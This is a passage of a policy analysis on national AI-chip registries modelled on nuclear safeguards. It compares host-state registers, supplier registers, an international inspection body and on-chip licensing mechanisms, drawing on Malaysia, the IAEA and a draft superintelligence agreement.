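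Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are at an earlier stage, which makes it easier to register chips as they arrive. Thailand's Board of Investment grants tax breaks to data centers, and its application files would provide an initial list of sites. An analyst at the property firm Savills saw more interest in Thailand as Malaysia tightened its scrutiny of data centers' power and water use. Strict chip reporting in one country could also shift interest to others, and chips would then collect wherever the authority was weakest. Of these countries, only Brazil has officials who have spent three decades exchanging nuclear inspections with Argentina through ABACC.

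### How many people it takes

A registry does not need a large staff. Suppose Malaysia sent two inspectors to each of its 117 projects twice a year, for three days at a time. That would come to

117 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 1,404 inspector-days,

compared with 889 for ABACC in 2020. If each inspector spent 120 days a year at sites and the rest on travel, reports and training, 12 could do the work. With analysts, lawyers and software staff, the office might have 30 people, about as many as Britain planned when it left Euratom. Britain's system was expected to cost around £9 million a year to run, which would buy fewer than 400 H100s.

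These are generous assumptions, since many of the 117 projects are unfinished and some will never hold an AI chip. Inspectors can also probably learn to read serial numbers faster than to measure plutonium. People who can recognise a false company structure will be harder to find, because banks and law firms want them too.

Rich supplier states are short of staff as well. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 people to control exports of every kind of civilian product with a military use, and only one export control officer posted abroad to cover Southeast Asia and Australia. It made roughly 1,500 checks on foreign buyers worldwide in 2023. Visiting Malaysia's 117 projects every quarter would take 468 checks a year, almost a third of that total.

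The November 2026 rule adds to this load because somebody must review each licence it requires for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who doubted that the bureau had written the rule itself and said he had never seen that before. If he is right, the bureau's staff must apply a rule they did not draft. A supplier state with one officer in the region has a practical interest in competent hosts, whatever it thinks of their motives.

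### Aid, supply conditions, home-state audits and a shared body

| Way to fill the gap | Law | Staff | Data | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid and training | Model texts and legal advice | Courses and loans of experts | Free software | Practice visits |
| Conditions on chip supply | The host passes a law to get more chips | The host has to hire its own | Operators must report | Operators must admit inspectors |
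| Audits by the provider's home state | No change | None in the host | Only that provider's chips | Only with the host's consent |
| Shared regional body | Each member still needs one | Pooled | One database | Pooled |

Aid is the easiest to accept, and the IAEA's missions are a good model for it, but it works only if the host wants a registry. Suppliers can give the host a reason to want one by attaching conditions to their exports. The 2009 agreement on civil nuclear cooperation between the United States and the Emirates made an Additional Protocol a precondition for American exports of nuclear material and equipment, and the Emirates brought its protocol into force in 2010. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department applied the idea to chips when it authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

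Recent events in Malaysia suggest how strong this pressure is. Its 2025 permit requirement followed demands from Washington. In November 2026, with new American controls expected, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers had stalled. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation. Within three days his ministry was checking Speedmatrix's imports with customs, and by 19 November a deputy minister had announced a review of chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The Megaspeed scandal also contributed, so the American rule does not fully explain these steps. So far the pressure has produced promises and investigations, which take less time than training inspectors.

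Supply conditions are currently flawed because the reports they generate go to the supplier state. The November rule, for example, exempts buyers with American headquarters or parent companies from the new licence requirement for the five countries, but Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter must report the transactions. Those reports inform the US government but not the Malaysian government. To fix this, the licence could require the operator to file the same inventory with the host's authority, and the supplier state could send that authority a list of every shipment. The host would then have two records to compare from the first day, whereas Singapore says it had less than that in 2025.

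A supplier could also release chips in stages. For an order of 50,000, it might ship 10,000 once the operator files an inventory with the host, another 20,000 once the host has a law requiring all holders to register, and the last 20,000 once the host's inspectors complete a count and a visiting team tests it. Both governments should agree on the stages beforehand. Otherwise the supplier could cite a new defect in the register to delay shipments whenever it wanted a concession on something else.

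This works only as long as the host wants the supplier's chips more than it dislikes the conditions. If Chinese chips become good enough for most customers and come without a reporting duty, the host can buy those instead. Unlike rules tied to American export controls, a law that covers every powerful chip, wherever it was made, would still apply to them.

Audits by the provider's home state could start soonest, since American cloud companies are already subject to American law. But Johor also hosts Tencent, Alibaba and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. It seems very unlikely that Malaysia would admit both Chinese and American government auditors to sites in Johor, or that either power would trust the other's findings. A regional body would avoid this problem and could share scarce specialists, although it would take longer to negotiate. It probably makes sense to use supply conditions and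 aid together now, with home-state audits for willing companies, and to let neighbouring states pool inspectors once each has a law for them to work under.

### Sovereignty and unequal treatment

Host governments can object that they would be enforcing another country's rules. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, says the country does not enforce export controls that others impose unilaterally, though it expects companies to take them into account and has promised its own independent checks under Malaysian law. A national registry fits that position better than the alternatives, because Malaysian officials would hold the data and decide when to enter a building. Without a registry, American officials have to rely on licences and sanctions, which can stop a Malaysian project without Malaysian input. The registry would also help the host government with its own concerns, such as data centers reserving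 power they do not use.

This answer fails if the host keeps the registry only as a copy for a foreign government. The agreement should therefore state what information the supplier may see and how it may use it. Totals, unmatched shipments and inspection results would normally be enough, and customers' names could stay with the host unless there were evidence of a violation.

The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer. The United States chose five countries for the new licence requirement because of a risk of diversion, but Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for the choice. A Malaysian company needs a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor can import by filing a report. The United States also has no register of the chips on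 its own territory.

A supplier could reply that the countries with the most diversion should expect the most scrutiny, and that an American parent company is easier to punish. Those points justify different levels of inspection, but not different duties to report. Nuclear safeguards have treated states even more unequally for half a century, though the five nuclear-weapon states softened the inequality with their voluntary offers. The United States could easily make a similar offer by registering the chips in its own commercial data centers on the form it asks Malaysia to use, and by publishing the criteria a country must meet to leave the list of five. A government would have more reason to train inspectors if it knew how to get off the list.

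## State registries compared with supplier and international registries

Others besides host governments could keep records of chips. Chip makers already know who bought most of them, an international body could send its own staff to count them, and engineers are working on chips that can report their location and what they compute. Anyone who recommends national registries on the nuclear model has to explain why these alternatives would be worse, or why these alternatives would still need national registries.

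### The case for national registers, premise by premise

The argument for the nuclear template can be set out as follows:

1. Governments can count AI chips.
2. Each state has jurisdiction over whoever holds chips on its territory.
3. States will accept outside checks on their counts.
4. An outside verifier exists that makes honest accounts worthwhile.
5. The count tracks what is dangerous.
6. States should therefore keep registers of chips, as they keep accounts of nuclear material, for outsiders to verify.

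The first two lines are enough for a government that only wants to catch smugglers. The rest matter to governments that want assurance about one another.

A registry needs to define what it counts, but Scher and colleagues concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They get around this by adding up a cluster's speed and memory, whatever its chips were designed for. Smuggled chips are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a range too wide to serve as a count. New chips, at least, come from very few places. Belfield points out that each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps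 in making AI chips have one to three.

Jurisdiction over chips does not give a state jurisdiction over everything people do with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents. The machines training one of these models exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. As with workloads split among cloud providers, no single authority can see the whole of such a training run. Still, every chip involved is in a building that some country's police can enter, which is not true of a model that anyone can copy. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for Taiwan like its three-party nuclear safeguards agreement.

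The nuclear record gives less reason to expect that states will accept outside checks. The states that accepted full inspection had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, to accept any inspections. Belfield proposes barring states without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips. That threat might persuade Malaysia or Brazil, but it has little force against the United States, and less against China as its own chip industry grows.

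Arms control between the superpowers is a better precedent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspections for 13 years at plants that had made the missiles. Inspectors could watch the gates continuously, weigh large vehicles as they left and in some cases X-ray them. START I led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Two hostile governments can evidently accept intrusive checks when each wants limits on the other.

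The United States and China have so far agreed on much less for AI. In September 2026 they arranged a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), but neither side has explained how this will work. None of these steps requires anyone to admit an inspector. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by researchers from both countries, explores the possibilities and limits of cooperation on verification.

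No outside verifier exists for compute, so the fourth premise is false today. Without one, a government that keeps an honest register gets no more credit abroad than a government that invents its figures. Supplier states can partly fill this gap, since they can already check a host's register against their own shipment records when deciding on a chip licence. Ansari also discusses the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. A similar group could judge whether a registry is well run, but it would be unlikely to find chips that a government was hiding.

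The link between the number of chips and the danger is weakening. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. On that trend, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take

10,000 / 3³ ≈ 370

chips in three years, and about 40 in five. Large clusters are the easiest to find, so a registry would get worse at finding the clusters that matter. A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a small one that falls below every threshold.

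The count still measures relative strength, because a country with a million chips can do more with any new method than a country with 10,000. That is useful to governments worried about a rival, but less so to anyone who thinks a fixed level of capability is dangerous, whoever reaches it. Belfield says he assumes computing power will keep driving progress, and that his proposals would be "much less motivating" otherwise. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms. To enforce this, they propose interviewing researchers and placing auditors in some organisations, and they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If such restrictions are necessary, counting chips is not enough, and nuclear accounting offers no model for restricting research.

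### A register kept by suppliers

The main advantage of a supplier register is that the seller writes the record, so a dishonest buyer cannot alter it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend relying more on tracking chips through the supply chain than on searching for secret data centers. A supplier register could also start quickly, because companies already keep sales records.

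*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a registry in which chip makers and their suppliers would report their production and sales to an internationally coordinated body. Inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs documents and purchase records from large cloud companies, sometimes in surprise audits. A manufacturer that hid chip sales would therefore have to falsify its production figures too.

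A supplier knows less and less about its hardware after the first sale, as the Megaspeed case showed. Someone in the host country has to report resales, moves and write-offs, most obviously the holder, under that country's law. To stay accurate for years, a supplier register would therefore need something very like a national register in each importing country.

A supplier register would also miss chips made by countries that do not take part. The United States and eight partners agreed in November 2026 to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. A group like this could run a supplier register, but China seems very unlikely to report its production to it. Pressure from suppliers may even increase the number of chips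 they cannot track. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry.

### An international body with its own inspectors

Scher and colleagues expect each power to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their November 2025 draft agreement gives inspectors continuing physical access to every cluster above its threshold. The draft still relies on national registers, which the inspectors would in effect be checking. Each party would have to send the international body a register of its clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, and an update at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their identifiers where available, and how they are connected.

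The checks would be much stricter than the IAEA's. A party would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, within the country or abroad, and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until the body had certified its destruction, which would prevent a false write-off like South Korea's. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and a plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Among the proposals, this is the most convincing way to deal with domestically made chips.

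The draft is weaker on undeclared sites. A challenge inspection, made at short notice where someone suspects a violation, would need the consensus of an executive council. The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. No government has a veto on the IAEA's Board. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. A veto would look like such a refusal, but a government might still use it because it would rather be suspected of a violation than have one proved.

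The two powers would have another protection against each other, because each would run its own intelligence operations and receive everything the international body collected, unfiltered. Smaller countries would mostly have to trust the body or one of the two powers.

The timetable is very ambitious. Scher and colleagues want the authorities to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take up to two years. They assume governments would have spent time preparing, and admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

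### Chips with built-in reporting

An inspector at a uranium plant can measure how enriched the material is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector at a data center would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one. The paper therefore calls for technology that monitors computing as it happens and ideally prevents violations. If this worked, a verifier would no longer have to rely on an operator's account of what its chips had done, and might need far fewer visits.

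In one design Ansari describes, each chip contains up to 10,000 small security blocks. Each block has an allowance of computation, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops part of the chip from functioning until a regulator issues a new, cryptographically signed licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add at most 400 million transistors to an H100's 80 billion, or 0.5 percent. Another design would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance.

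Space on the chip is therefore not the main obstacle. Ansari rated the 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working and how well they suit different kinds of agreement. He found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include meters that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches. He rated physical inspection as usable now and a chip registry as achievable in the near term. The advanced on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and he acknowledges that secret research may be further along.

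Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate security processor attached to the chip. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But the engineers would first have to find those chips, so this faster route depends on an existing register of them.

The mechanisms also might not stop a state. A well-equipped laboratory can take a chip apart and alter it, but Ansari considers it implausible that even a government would do this to thousands of chips one by one. A government could do far more damage by inserting a flaw at the factory, because every chip in the production run would then give false reports. Baker and colleagues also list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of built-in features. China and the United States each have reason to distrust the other's chips, China because they might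 contain a hidden switch and the United States because they might report falsely about themselves.

### The four options on the same tests

The table compares the options as their supporters describe them. The times for the first two are rough guesses, based on how long Britain took to set up its nuclear safeguards office and on the fact that sales records already exist.

| Test | National registers | Supplier register | International body | Built-in mechanisms |
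|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to a dishonest state | Weak unless outsiders check it | Good for first sales, poor after resale | Good at declared sites; the two main powers can block challenge inspections | Good, unless the state controls the factory |
| Domestically made chips | Included by law, but the state controls the figures | Missing if the producing country stays out | Included from the factory onwards | Included only if domestic factories build the mechanisms in |
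| Acceptability to China and the United States | Highest, since each keeps its own records | Acceptable to the United States, very unlikely for China | Neither is ready for it | Low for chips that the other side can switch off |
| Time to build | Two or three years | Months for a basic version | Up to two years after an agreement enters into force | Roughly 5½ to 8 years |
| If one party withdraws | Others keep the old figures but can no longer check them | Suppliers can stop new sales but cannot recall chips | The party must give up or disable its clusters, if it complies | Its chips stop working once their licences expire |

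The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to leave with three months' notice, and North Korea left it before testing a nuclear weapon. A government that leaves a compute agreement could misuse its chips much sooner than it could turn reactor fuel into a bomb, because the chips need no conversion. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable.

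A state that withdraws to build a forbidden model is the least likely to cooperate with this, so the draft lets the other parties resort to sabotage or military strikes. Scher and colleagues also mention less violent options, such as placing important data centers in third countries or giving each power a switch that could shut down the other's clusters. The mutual switch would deter withdrawal best, but it would also let each government cripple the other's economy in an unrelated quarrel, so it is probably the option they are least likely to agree to.

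None of the other three options makes national registers unnecessary. Suppliers need somebody to report resales, the draft agreement relies on each party's declaration, and the quickest way to add new mechanisms requires knowing where the old chips are. Ansari recommends starting with domestic regulation, then adding bilateral enforcement and finally multilateral verification. He thinks common standards for chip registries should come before the more ambitious technology. This is a strong practical argument for national registers, but only as a first stage, because without the later stages other governments would have little reason to believe them.

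### Whether the IAEA is the wrong comparison

Some critics think that comparing AI chips with nuclear material is misleading. Nuclear material is radioactive, so border guards can detect it, while a chip looks like other electronics. Stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the owner's accounts, but a thief can copy a model without removing the original. The nuclear system also took decades to build and still has gaps, and regulators are unlikely to have that long for AI. Ansari cites one sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over computing networks, which he considers unrealistic at best.

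If these critics are right, the comparison could lead governments to spend ten years negotiating an agency when they needed something quicker, or to mistake a well-kept inventory for control over AI.

One reply is that governments can borrow the IAEA's accounting methods without copying the institution. Opening balances, matched reports from buyer and seller, physical inventories and random samples do not depend on radioactivity, and warehouses and banks use most of them. The institution could be modelled more on the Financial Action Task Force, or on the chemical weapons treaty, from which the draft agreement takes its challenge inspections. Ansari cites a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which concluded that no single one is a perfect model.

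This reply works well for chips that somebody has declared. It works less well for finding what a state has left out, which is the problem that has troubled the IAEA most. The methods that transfer most easily to chips check whether a declaration is correct. Environmental sampling helped the IAEA judge whether a declaration was complete, but it has no good substitute for chips yet, because a finished training run leaves no particles to collect.

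### Evidence that would change the choice

How well a supplier registry works depends on how many advanced chips China will make for itself. The assessments that Ansari reviews differ widely: one puts China generations behind in key manufacturing equipment, while another describes Chinese chips as approaching recent Western designs. If China comes to supply most of its own needs, a supplier registry will miss one of the two countries that matter most, and outsiders will need access to Chinese factories or their records. Estimates based on what those factories consume would give an early indication of their output.

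The same trend limits the time available for built-in mechanisms, because their supporters rely on a few manufacturers to install them. Ansari estimates that this concentration of manufacturing could erode by about 2032, or 2036 if change is slower. If serious development began in January 2027, his timetable would put the mechanisms into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which is too late for the 2032 estimate but early enough for the 2036 one.

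People also disagree about how fast the number of chips needed for dangerous uses is shrinking. If it falls by two thirds each year, the relevant clusters will soon be too small to find through registers and inspections. Built-in mechanisms would remain effective for longer, since a meter works the same way in a cluster of 40 chips as in one of 40,000, but they too would fail if ordinary consumer hardware became sufficient. Researchers can gather direct evidence on the rate each year by measuring how much computing developers need to match an older model's performance.

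It is easier to find out whether mechanisms in a chip could withstand a determined government. Ansari notes that nobody has yet built the leading designs or tested them against physical attack. Two rival governments could each commission a prototype and give it to the other's laboratories to break. They would not need an inspection agreement, and each would learn how far it could rely on the other's chips.

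Laboratory research cannot show whether the United States and China would admit each other's inspectors. The two governments could test this on a small scale by each listing the chips at one commercial data center and letting the other count them. Such a trial would provide more evidence than further declarations.
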